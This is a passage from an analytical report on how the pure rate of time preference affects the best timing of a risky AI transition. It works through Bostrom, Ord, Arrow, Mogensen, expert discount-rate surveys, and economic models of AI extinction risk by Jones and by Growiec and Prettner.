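How much people lose by waiting for the benefits of a transition depends on when the good years end. Suppose a successful transition would bring a billion good years whenever it came. A century's delay would then postpone those years without removing any, and at a ρ of zero, postponing them loses no value. If the good years must instead end on a fixed date, such as when the stars burn out, the delay removes a century of them, or one part in ten million. The net loss is smaller still, since people will be living ordinary lives during the wait.

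*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth. If minds could be run on computers, the estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second. To someone who adds up welfare without discounting it, this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

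Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while a decision today could realistically change the date by only years or decades. A decade's delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, whereas one more percentage point in the chance of survival would be worth a hundredth of it. The huge numbers appear on both sides of this comparison and cancel out, so only the fractions matter. He calculated that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

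The paper's title has misled some readers about this. The EA Forum entry *astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss of the whole future through extinction, while Bostrom coined it for the much smaller loss from starting late.

Later longtermists have built on the same reasoning. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord rejects pure time preference and proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity could then take a long time to reflect before making any irreversible choice about its future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger claim that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. Both arguments require that the future could be very long and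 that people can affect it now, but not a forecast of exactly how long humanity will last.

These conclusions require both zero time preference and the impersonal view of who counts, and Ramsey's argument does not establish the impersonal view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that he took the number of future people as given. He also assumed that no misfortune would destroy the community's savings. His reason for treating dates impartially applies to people who will certainly exist. Someone could accept it and still deny that failing to create a person is a loss.

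### How long a delay is one percentage point worth?

A short formula shows how much Bostrom's exchange rate depends on discounting. Let s be the chance that the transition succeeds if it happens now, and s′ the chance if it happens after a delay of T years. Suppose the prize loses value at the rate k for each year it is late. The delay is worthwhile as long as s′ × e^(−kT) is greater than s. The longest worthwhile delay is therefore

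T = ln(s′/s)/k

If the delay raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, and time preference is the only cost of waiting, this becomes

T = ln(0.91/0.90)/ρ

The logarithm is about 0.011. The formula leaves out the value of life during the wait, which makes little difference when the prize is very large.

| Yearly cost of delay | Success rises from 90% to 91% | From 50% to 51% | From 10% to 11% |
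|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 2.0 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.1% | 11 years | 20 years | 95 years |
| One in a million | 11,000 years | 20,000 years | 95,000 years |
| One in a billion | 11 million years | 20 million years | 95 million years |

Raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth a longer delay when success is unlikely, because the proportional improvement is larger. But most of the variation is down the columns, where increasing the loss from waiting from one in a billion to 3% shortens the worthwhile delay by a factor of 30 million, whatever the starting chance of success.

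The bottom row reproduces Bostrom's result. If the usable future lasts a billion years and ends on a fixed date, each year of delay uses up about a billionth of it. A gain of one percentage point is then worth at least 10 million years of delay, whatever the starting point. The minimum applies to a rise from 99% to 100%.

So the first column can represent any proportional yearly loss from delay, including time preference, background hazard or a loss of usable resources. When several of these apply, k is their sum. With a hazard of 0.1% and no time preference, the percentage point is worth 11 years of delay. Adding a ρ of one in a million shortens that by only about four days, while a ρ of 1% shortens it to one year. A planner therefore needs to know whether ρ is small compared with the background hazard, not whether it is exactly zero.

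Bostrom said in 2003 that his view of the waste could accommodate "some degree of time-discounting", but the table shows that his exchange rate can accommodate very little. A ρ of one in a million reduces the worthwhile delay from 11 million years to 11,000, even though at that rate the weight of anyone's welfare would take almost 700,000 years to halve. At 0.1%, it is still worth waiting several years for safety, but safety no longer has absolute priority over speed.

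### Discounting the future after a success

Longtermists' second objection to discounting is that it gives almost no weight to the distant future. At a ρ of 1%, 99% of the total weight of an endless future falls within the first 460 years, and at 0.1%, within the first 4,600. A successful transition might determine how people live for far longer than either period.

Suppose a transition now would give humanity a thousand good years, and that slightly more preparation would give it a billion good years of the same quality. With no time preference, the second future is worth a million times as much as the first. At a ρ of 1% a year, the two are worth the equivalent of 99.995 and 100 undiscounted years, so a planner with that rate would refuse to delay the transition by two days to get the longer future.

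Preparation may make a successful transition more durable as well as more likely, for instance by giving people time to set up institutions that can correct later mistakes. A planner with a positive ρ gives almost no weight to durability beyond a few centuries, and so will stop preparing too early by the longtermist's standard, even if both give the same estimate of p(t).

A planner who favours present welfare may still care a good deal about extinction, since billions of people would die at once. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that, contrary to what many people assume, such a preference probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. This is compatible with the longtermist complaint, because the planner can have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe this century and yet be almost indifferent to whether civilisation lasts a thousand years or a billion.

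### Does rejecting time preference mean waiting millions of years?

Whether zero time preference recommends a delay of 10 million years depends on how quickly the risk falls. The exchange rate gives the longest wait worth accepting for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, which may be longer than the best wait. Many people find a delay of 10 million years absurd and conclude that something must be wrong with zero time preference, but that objection needs to take into account when the theory would recommend such a delay.

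In the worked example, where the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait for humanity is 37.7 years if the yearly cost of delay is 0.1%. It rises to 103 years if the cost is one in a million, and to 169 years if it is one in a billion. Each thousandfold reduction in the cost adds only about 66 years, because by then there is hardly any risk left to remove. Slower progress lengthens the wait, but even if the risk falls by 1% a year and the cost is one in a billion, the best date is about 1,500 years away. The best wait reaches millions of years only if the risk falls as slowly as about one part in a million a year and the cost of delay is almost zero.

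The loss from waiting is probably larger than that. At an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have no realistic chance of surviving for 10 million years, and its chance of survival would fall by more than one percentage point within 11 years. Ord's rough estimates in *The Precipice* imply a similar hazard. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence that does not share human aims. If the AI risk is the transition risk, about 7% a century remains for everything else, or about 0.07% a year. Cutting the transition risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 14 years. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom says only that very long delays "can theoretically" be best from an impersonal standpoint.

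The hazard might not stay so high, however. Ord estimates the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century. If humanity could remove the dangers it creates without going through the transition, one percentage point would again be worth a wait of about 11,000 years. Because of background hazard, someone with no time preference would not wait that long in the world as it is, but waiting could still be right in a safer world.

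A critic could pose a case in which humanity can wait 10 million years in perfect safety, at today's standard of living, and thereby raise the chance of a vast future from 90% to 91%. Someone who adds up welfare impartially should accept the wait if the future is long enough. But the total also includes the welfare of the people who live during the wait, some 400,000 generations of them. If their lives are worth living, those years are far from wasted, though these people lose the difference between an ordinary life and a much better one. The case is still uncomfortable, but that may be because so many people would give up so much for one percentage point, rather than because of the claim that dates don't matter.

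Defenders sometimes appeal to moral uncertainty. A planner who finds the impartiality argument convincing might still give some credence to a positive ρ and hope that a compromise will avoid the extreme result. Whether it does depends on how she compares the two views. Suppose she gives equal credence to a ρ of zero and a ρ of 3%, and sets the yearly loss from other sources of delay at one in a billion. If she treats the prize as equally important on both views, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of about nine months. If she instead measures the prize in years of present life, it is worth a billion years at a ρ of zero and about 33 at a ρ of 3%. The zero-ρ view then dominates her calculation, and the acceptable delay is again almost 11 million years. Moral uncertainty by itself does not favour moderation, and she would need an independent reason for choosing one scale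 over the other.

The other common answer is that morality doesn't require unlimited sacrifices. Critics of a zero rate have long objected that it would require each generation to save most of its income for the next. Parfit replies that if no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, people should say so directly and leave the discount rate at zero. A limit on sacrifice and a discount rate can lead to different choices. Suppose that, at the same cost to people today, a government could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one in the distant future. A discount rate may favour preventing the minor one, but a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to do so, because both options require the same sacrifice.

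This answer is a strong one for the timing problem. With a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about three-fifths of the people alive today would die during a wait of 37.7 years. If a successful transition would have greatly lengthened their lives, they would lose many years of life, a far greater sacrifice than money. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose what is best for the far future when the stakes are very high, the choice breaks no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. A philanthropist deciding where to give money may well meet the last condition, but it is much less clear that someone who would die waiting for a cure does.

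But being allowed to refuse a sacrifice does not entitle people to endanger others. Going ahead after 9.4 years, the best date for existing people with equal quality and no time preference, would expose everyone, including children and people who would rather wait, to an 18.6% risk of death. Someone who accepts zero time preference can therefore believe that the later date is better and that the living have no duty to bear the whole burden of waiting for it, but that they still may not go ahead whenever they like.

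## The case for positive time preference

Most defenders of positive time preference argue from how much people alive now would have to sacrifice under a zero rate, from the mathematics of an endless future, from the ties between neighbouring generations, or from what people actually want. Few claim that happiness in 2100 is worth less than happiness today. When applied to a risky transition, some of these arguments give a reason to hurry towards a better future, while others only limit what people today must give up for it. For one argument, a rate so small that it moved the best date by about three days would be enough.

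### Would impartial people save two-thirds of their income?

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow found the demand for impartiality reasonable but rejected a zero rate because of what it implies about saving. Because markets don't record ethical judgements, he proposed testing a discount rate indirectly, by working out how much people would save if they followed it in an ideally run economy and rejecting the rate if the answer is not credible.

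In his example, capital produces all output, and each unit of capital yields the same return, α, however much of it there is. On the best path, the return on capital equals the consumption discount rate, so α = ρ + ηg, and consumption grows at the rate g = (α − ρ)/η. For capital to grow that fast, people must reinvest the share g/α of their income. The savings rate is therefore

s = (α − ρ)/(ηα)

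If ρ is zero, α cancels and the savings rate is 1/η, as Ramsey found in 1928. Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which would mean saving at least two-thirds of income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey also remarked that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

Arrow concluded that ρ must be positive and tentatively proposed about 1%. The savings rates below assume a return on capital of 5%.

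| | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| ρ = 1% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| ρ = 3% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

At this return, Arrow's ρ of 1% does little to solve the problem he raised. It lowers saving only from 67% to 53% of income, and anyone who finds 67% incredible will probably find 53% incredible too. Lowering saving to 25% would take a ρ of about 3.1%.

The two-thirds figure also depends heavily on the assumption that extra capital never becomes less productive. If technical progress drives growth instead, and returns fall as capital accumulates, then with ρ at zero the return on capital settles at ηg in the long run. Capital grows at g, so people need to save only 1/η of what capital earns. If capital earns a third of all income and η is 1.5, they save about 22% of their income. The first generations might have to save more while they built up the capital,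 but the long-run savings rate is no longer outlandish. Mogensen likewise notes that, under some assumptions about technical progress, extreme sacrifices aren't required even without exponential time discounting.

A higher η would also lower saving. In Arrow's model, an η of 4 brings saving down to 25% even with no time preference, because later, richer people gain so little from another unit of consumption. But an η that high would also justify very wasteful transfers from rich to poor today, as Stern and Taylor pointed out to Nordhaus.

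Raising η and raising ρ have similar effects on savings policy but different effects on the best date for a transition. A higher η means that extra consumption adds less welfare, so it lowers the quality ratio, q1/q0. In the worked example, where the transition risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, this does not change humanity's best date, which stays at 37.7 years if ρ is zero and success ends the risk of extinction. But a ρ of 1% brings the date forward to 15.8 years if the prize is very large. Existing people who expect a tenfold improvement and have no time preference would go ahead after 9.1 years. If a higher η cut that improvement to a doubling, they would wait 9.2 years. If they had a ρ of 3% instead, they would wait only 4.1 years.

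Beard and Kaczmarek would nevertheless put some of the concern for equality into ρ. They treat η as an empirical measure of how much welfare people get from consumption. They think the discount on welfare, ρ, should express a further moral judgement, that welfare matters less when it goes to people who are already well off. Parfit had objected that some future people will be poor, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that, in fairness, those rich contemporaries should help them. Sacrifices for today's poor would have been a heavy burden on wealthy Victorians, while today's billionaires could do much more and remain extremely well off.

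That is a reasonable view of who should bear the burden, but it has odd implications for timing. If people will be very well off after a successful transition, a planner who cares about equality has a reason to give their gains less weight, and so to accept less risk for them. Putting that concern into ρ can instead lead her to go ahead sooner, at a higher risk, to reach those gains early. The concern therefore belongs in the values of q1 and q0, where it has the effect she intends.

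The objection from sacrifice also gives no basis for comparing two future dates. A discount rate gives welfare in 2300 less weight than welfare in 2200, although treating the two alike requires no sacrifice from anyone alive today. Parfit replies that people should state a limit on sacrifice directly, which fits the objection better, and Arrow comes close to this view himself. In the last part of his lecture, he suggests that each generation may give its own welfare full weight and the welfare of all later generations a single lower weight. On this view, people recognise an impersonal obligation to posterity but needn't comply with it fully.

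Arrow derives a positive discount rate from this by treating saving as a game between generations. Each generation decides how much capital to leave, knowing that the next will also favour itself. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed this game in 1968. Its outcome is roughly the path that a single planner with a constant discount rate would choose, even though no generation discounts in that way. The constant rate therefore describes how the generations behave and is not a weight that any of them endorses.

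The argument also works only if each generation can revise what the last one did, and Arrow sets irreversible investments aside. A transition is irreversible, so the generation that attempts it decides for everyone afterwards, and later generations cannot respond. His proposal then supports only giving extra weight to the people making the choice. That may well favour an earlier date, because those people are dying while they wait, but it is not a reason to discount later welfare year by year.

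### Infinitely many generations

A second argument is that equal treatment of generations breaks down if there is no last generation. Arrow credits it to Tjalling Koopmans and calls it "a crushing answer" to the case for impartiality. But Koopmans did not regard it as an ethical defence of discounting, and in 1965 he stated an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

Arrow illustrates the problem with an investment that only the first generation can make. For each unit it gives up, every later generation receives a small extra amount, forever. Without time preference, each finite loss produces an infinite gain, so the first generation should keep giving up more until it has given up its entire income. Arrow argues that the example matters even if no such investment exists, because a sound ranking of outcomes should handle any physically possible choice.

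The formal results concern rankings of infinite streams of welfare, with one number for each generation. Full impartiality would mean that rearranging the generations makes no difference to how good a stream is. That already conflicts with the principle, usually named after Vilfredo Pareto, that a stream is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Compare these two streams:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

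1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The second stream is better for the first generation and worse for nobody. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and under full impartiality they are equally good.

Economists therefore usually ask for less, namely that swapping any finite number of generations should make no difference. Even this causes trouble:

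- Koopmans (1960) did not assume impatience. He assumed that the ranking is continuous (tiny changes in a stream never cause a jump in its place), that it responds to improvements, and that it meets some consistency conditions on choices over time. He showed that such a ranking must display impatience.
- Peter Diamond (1965) showed that no complete and continuous ranking of all infinite streams can both obey the Pareto principle and treat finite swaps as neutral.
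- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity and found that no numerical measure of welfare satisfies the other two conditions. Their proof constructs a family of streams too numerous to list one by one, each of which would need an interval of numbers to itself, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals.

These theorems rule out only certain forms of impartiality. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto principle if it doesn't have to be continuous, although nobody can write one down explicitly. Planners can also use a partial ranking. One such rule compares the total welfare of two plans up to each year, and counts a plan as better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule can't compare every pair of plans, but it settles many practical cases.

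In the timing problem, suppose ρ is zero and a successful transition removes all danger forever. Every date with some chance of success then has infinite expected value, so these totals can't rank the dates. Expected welfare over a finite period can, because the date with the higher chance of success always moves ahead if the period is long enough. The rule therefore selects the date that maximises that chance, which is 37.7 years from now in the worked example.

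If the future is finite, the difficulty does not arise, because one can add up everyone's welfare. A constant hazard has almost the same effect, because it keeps the expected total finite.

Anyone who still wants a positive ρ for the sake of the theorems can use a tiny one, such as one in a million per year, because the theorems set no minimum. That rate would bring humanity's best date forward by about three days, so this argument gives almost no support to an earlier transition.

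Even with a finite future, zero time preference can require very large sacrifices. Suppose people can give up some of this year's consumption, and every later year then gains 1% of the amount. With an annual hazard of 0.1% and no time preference, the expected returns add up to ten times the sacrifice. If η is 1, people should give up about 90% of the year's consumption. If η is 3, they should still give up a little over half. Arrow anticipated this problem and distinguished the infinite case from the "weak Koopmans argument", which is an objection to very high sacrifices as well as total ones. The weak version still applies when the future is finite, but it repeats the savings argument and is open to the same replies.

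### Closer ties to nearer generations

Stern called partiality towards nearer generations the only ethical argument for pure time preference with some traction. Mogensen defends a version he calls "discounting for kinship". The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, the one after it of our grandchildren and their cousins, and the tie weakens with each generation. Our reasons for favouring nearer generations are agent-relative, like a parent's reasons for special concern about her own child, because they depend on how the person acting is related to those affected.

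However, most people in any future generation are not one's descendants. A citizen of a rich country choosing between helping poor strangers today and in 2100 has no family tie to either group, so kinship gives her no reason to favour the earlier one.

Mogensen answers by considering the reasons that people have together. Suppose Hiroko's son and Nadezhda's daughter are drowning, along with a third person whom neither parent knows. The parents can save exactly two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither parent has a special reason to save the other's child rather than the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Mogensen argues that present humanity as a whole could likewise have a shared reason to favour the next generation over later ones, because everyone born into it will be the child of somebody alive now. He applies this argument to problems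 that need international coordination, and mentions risks from artificial intelligence as an example.

He leaves several questions about this shared reason open. A group that includes Hiroko is not her son's parent, so it can't simply inherit her reason. It is also unclear whether humanity as a whole, which has no procedure for making collective decisions, can have reasons of its own, or what those reasons would imply for its individual members. A government or company that attempted a transition on its own could not easily claim to be acting on humanity's reasons.

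Parfit argued that special ties make no difference to the infliction of grave harms. Mogensen disagrees, since it seems much worse to divert a runaway trolley towards one's own child than towards a stranger, even to save five people. This is plausible, but it shows only that a parent may refuse to sacrifice her child. Going ahead early for the benefit of nearer generations looks more like a parent endangering strangers to improve her child's life, which the trolley case does not justify.

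The discount rate also depends on how fast such ties weaken. If concern halved with each generation, as genetic relatedness does, generations 25 years apart would give a constant discount rate of about 2.8% a year. But Mogensen does not rest his case on genes, and he agrees with Parfit that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. Only this added concern can fade, so even the most remote descendant should never count for less than an unrelated person living now.

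This argument supports only a limited discount. At 1.5% a year, one person's welfare today would outweigh that of 1,710 people 500 years from now. Someone who accepted that weight on grounds of kinship would also have to put one member of the group ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks shows "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". If the group is all of humanity, there are no living strangers, but he argues that this shouldn't license a steeper discount because it is an accident that we haven't discovered other human beings on another planet. He suggests that the weight on a future person's welfare should never fall below about 1/500 of the weight on a present person's.

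Suppose that concern halves every 25 years but levels off at a floor of 1/500 of its initial level. (This is only roughly right because it attaches concern to dates, when concern actually depends on a person's generation and lasts as long as she lives.) The implied discount rate starts near 2.8% a year, falls to about 1.4% after 225 years, and is close to 0.001% after 500.

In the worked example for humanity, suppose success would bring a million years of much better life. If concern halved every 25 years with no floor, the best date would be about 8 years away. With the floor of 1/500, it is about 36 years away, close to the 37.7 years that follow from no discounting. At that weight, a million years are still worth 2,000 fully weighted years, compared with about 36 from the part that fades, so a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total value. If the future after success were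 likely to last only about a thousand years, the part that fades would matter much more, and the best date would again be between 8 and 9 years away.

A rate that declines like this also makes plans unstable, because each generation is most strongly tied to the people nearest to it. Someone who decided again in about thirty years, using the same kind of weights, would go ahead after about 34 years instead of 36. Economists usually count such changes of plan against a discount rate. Mogensen does not, because successive generations are different people with different loyalties, and disagreement between them is not inconsistency.

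Kinship therefore gives a real reason to discount, but it makes the best date much earlier only if the future at stake is fairly short. Much of the discount is also optional. Mogensen thinks people may put themselves ahead of their descendants but needn't, and that morality permits far more favouritism towards close relatives than it requires. A generation could choose to forgo that favouritism and wait the full 37.7 years. Mogensen also warns that discounting for kinship does not rule out very great sacrifices for later people.

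### Deferring to what people want

The remaining argument is that people prefer benefits sooner, and perhaps a government should respect that preference instead of imposing its own ethical judgment. Robinson's *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes a version based on consumer sovereignty. In an idealised market, the interest rate reflects how people trade present consumption against future consumption. It also equals the return lost when public projects displace private ones. On this view, the government should therefore adopt the market rate as its discount rate.

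This was a large part of the quarrel between Stern and Nordhaus over climate policy. Stern, whose ρ allowed only for the chance of extinction, treated the discount rate as an ethical matter. Nordhaus thought the rate should reflect the returns people actually earn and accept, and he used a ρ that Mogensen gives as 1.5% and Greaves as 1%. He complained that Stern had adopted "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and that Stern's impartiality came from British utilitarianism. Mogensen replies that John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

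In the worked example with a very large prize, someone with Stern's view would wait 37.7 years, while someone with a ρ of 1.5% would wait about 12.7. So the dispute over ρ matters more for timing than it did for climate policy, where it accounted for less than half of the difference between the two discount rates.

Market rates don't settle the dispute, however, because they show at most the sum of ρ and the growth term. Suppose the rate is 4.5% and consumption grows 2% a year. Then ρ is 2.5% if η is 1 and 0.5% if η is 2. An economist valuing a small project can use 4.5% either way, but only ρ belongs in the timing problem, so the same market evidence is compatible with a best date of either 8.8 or 21.1 years.

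There is also no single market rate. The US government's 1992 figure, based on the return on corporate investment, was 7%. Arrow points out that such returns include a reward for risk, and that an investor who bought short-term US government debt between 1889 and 1978 would have earned about 1% a year after inflation. With his values for η and growth, the growth term alone is 1.8%, so the safe rate would imply a ρ of −0.8% and the corporate rate 5.2%. The formula is simple and leaves out risk, so these values probably shouldn't be taken literally, but they show that we can learn little about ρ from market rates.

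Even a reliable measure of private impatience might not be the right one for public choices. Arrow cites work from the 1960s by Amartya Sen, Stephen Marglin and Robert Lind, who observed that people care about others, now and in the future, in ways that their own savings decisions don't capture. Someone may save little on her own for strangers in the next century and still support a policy under which everyone saves for them. People also don't discount at a constant rate when asked directly. In a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues about programmes to save lives, respondents gave benefits a hundred years away little more weight than benefits two hundred years away.

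The case for deferring to people's time preferences is strongest within a single life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) compares impatience to supporting a basketball team. A fan may care more about her team winning in 2022 than in 2030. Perhaps she can't defend that preference, but then she can't defend caring about the team either. If morality is about satisfying people's preferences, hers count. This reasoning doesn't extend across generations, because no one has a preference between her own welfare now and someone else's in 2150 that both of them would have reason to respect. Cowen makes the related point that the first term of the Ramsey rule drops out over the long run if we refuse to apply time preference between generations.

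Deferring to people's own preferences therefore supports discounting the benefits that people now alive would get from a better post-transition future. If they expect much better lives, their impatience brings the best date forward, but if they expect only longer lives of the same quality, it pushes the date back. A government that defers to its citizens would need to know what they expect to gain as well as how impatient they are. It would also have to choose one date for people with very different discount rates, and those who preferred to wait could not opt out of the risk.

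### Rates in surveys and official guidance

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked experts which discounting values they would recommend to an international organisation for public projects lasting more than a century. They approached 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 180 of them gave a rate of pure time preference. The mean was 1.1%, the median 0.5% and the most common answer zero. About 38% gave a figure between 0 and 0.1%, but answers ranged up to 8%. The survey did not confirm the broad consensus on a zero or near-zero rate that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

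The differences can move the date by decades. The table uses the worked example for humanity, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a very large prize.

| ρ | Who holds it | Best date | Transition risk on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most common answer in the survey | 37.7 years | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | Median answer | 21.1 years | 5.4% |
| 1.1% | Mean answer | 15.1 years | 10.2% |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus, as Mogensen reports him | 12.7 years | 13.2% |
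| 8% | Highest answer | 1.3 years | 43% |

The experts agreed much more about the overall discount rate for public projects. Their median was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. Frikk Nesje, who co-wrote the study, and his co-authors later put the same questions to philosophers who work on discounting, who also favoured about 2%. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports 29 participants, so the result is only a rough guide to the profession. It is also little evidence about ρ, because a rate of 2% could come entirely from the growth term or entirely from pure time preference. According to the study's title, the two professions agree "for different reasons".

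The simple Ramsey rule doesn't reproduce the discount rates economists recommend either. When Drupp and colleagues combined each expert's own values of ρ, η and growth, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median rate the experts recommended. Considerations outside the formula may explain part of the gap. Experts who raised uncertainty in their comments recommended rates about 0.7 points lower, and those who raised environmental scarcity about one point lower. We therefore can't reliably infer an expert's view of time preference from the discount rate they recommend.

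Official discount rates need the same care. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance on regulation used 3% and 7%, both derived from market returns. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw it and reinstate the 2003 version. None of these rates includes an explicit judgement about ρ.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* sets a rate of 3.5% for short-term proposals. Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that this consists of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rate for health is 1.5% because it leaves out the growth term, which makes it the closest official figure to a discount rate on welfare. Using 1.5% as the sum of time preference and background hazard puts the best date in the worked example about 13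 years away.

In their independent review for the Treasury, completed in June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the standard rate to 3% but keeping ρ at 0.5%. They consider both zero and 0.5% plausible values for ρ and acknowledge that there is little good evidence on what the public prefers. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains their findings and the government's formal response.

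They also advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on standard discount rates for the largest decisions. They recommend an explicit analysis of welfare for effects more than about 125 years away and for projects big enough to transform the economy. For projects that span generations, they want officials to report the undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A transition that might end in extinction would meet all three criteria. The people who recommend keeping the 0.5% in the British formula offer it as a working figure for choosing among projects like roads and hospitals, not as a measure of how much the distant future matters.

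## What economic models of growth and catastrophe find when the discount rate varies

Economists have also built models for decisions whose worst outcome is extinction. In most of them, a planner maximises expected welfare and weighs faster growth against a chance of losing everything. The discount rate ρ usually appears in these models, but it often matters less than η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (The papers write η as γ or θ, and in these models the same number also measures aversion to risk.)

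If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. If η is above 1, utility is bounded, and welfare approaches a ceiling however much people consume. A planner then has only a limited amount to gain from growth but would still lose all future welfare if humanity went extinct.

### When the discount rate cancels out

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. In this model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume at the new level forever. T therefore determines how much growth and risk the planner accepts, not when the AI is launched.

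If the survivors' yearly welfare is u(c), expected welfare per person is

e^(−0.01T) × u(c)/ρ

ρ only rescales the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best T. The planner should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, a ratio of 10 here. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about 6 years of consumption, because people there value it at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

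People value a year of life more as they get richer, and η determines how fast that value rises. If η is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If η is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If η is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

The estimated risk matters just as much. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on at any of these values of η.

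### A single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the transition in this report. The planner either adopts the AI now or never does. Adoption carries a one-off risk of immediate extinction, but if it succeeds, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest risk worth taking corresponds to the now-or-never limit in the timing model, not to the threshold p*, because the planner can't wait for a safer attempt.

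Jones discounts at an effective rate equal to ρ plus the individual death rate minus the birth rate. He sets the effective rate at 2%, and the table applies his formulas to other rates. The last two columns cover the case where success immediately brings infinite consumption.

| Effective discount rate | η = 1, growth of 10% | η = 2, growth of 10% | η = 2, infinite consumption | η = 3, infinite consumption |
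|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 24% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 11% | 5.1% | 11.9% | 5.5% |

If η is 1, a more patient planner accepts more risk, because the gap in welfare between the two growth paths widens forever. In the last two columns, a more patient planner accepts less risk. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling without the AI, so the planner is weighing the temporary gain of getting there sooner against the permanent loss from extinction.

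With infinite consumption and η at 2, the tolerable risk is

(1/7) × d/(d + 0.02)

where d is the effective discount rate. The first factor comes from the value of a year of life. If that value is 6 and η is 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the greatest welfare that consumption can provide. The second factor allows for ordinary growth, which would narrow the remaining gap over time. A higher discount rate brings the second factor closer to 1 but leaves the first alone.

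This is why bounded utility can make a planner cautious at any discount rate. Even someone who cared only about the present moment would refuse an extinction risk above 14.3% in exchange for infinite consumption if η is 2, or above 7.7% if η is 3. If η is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable at every positive discount rate, a result Jones finds unappealing.

### How close people already are to the ceiling

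*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (revised April 2026), models a planner who compares growth of 1.75% a year with much faster growth after AI takes over economic decisions. The paper varies ρ from 0.2% to 5%. If a badly designed AI would kill everyone immediately and growth after a success is 30% a year, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is as follows:

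| ρ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but their figures show this only when η is 1 or less. When η is above 1, patience usually lowers the acceptable risk, as it does in Jones's model with infinite consumption.

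The acceptable risk depends far more on η than on ρ. With η at 1, raising ρ from 1% to 5% roughly halves the acceptable risk. With ρ at 3%, raising η from 1 to 1.5 divides it by about 160.

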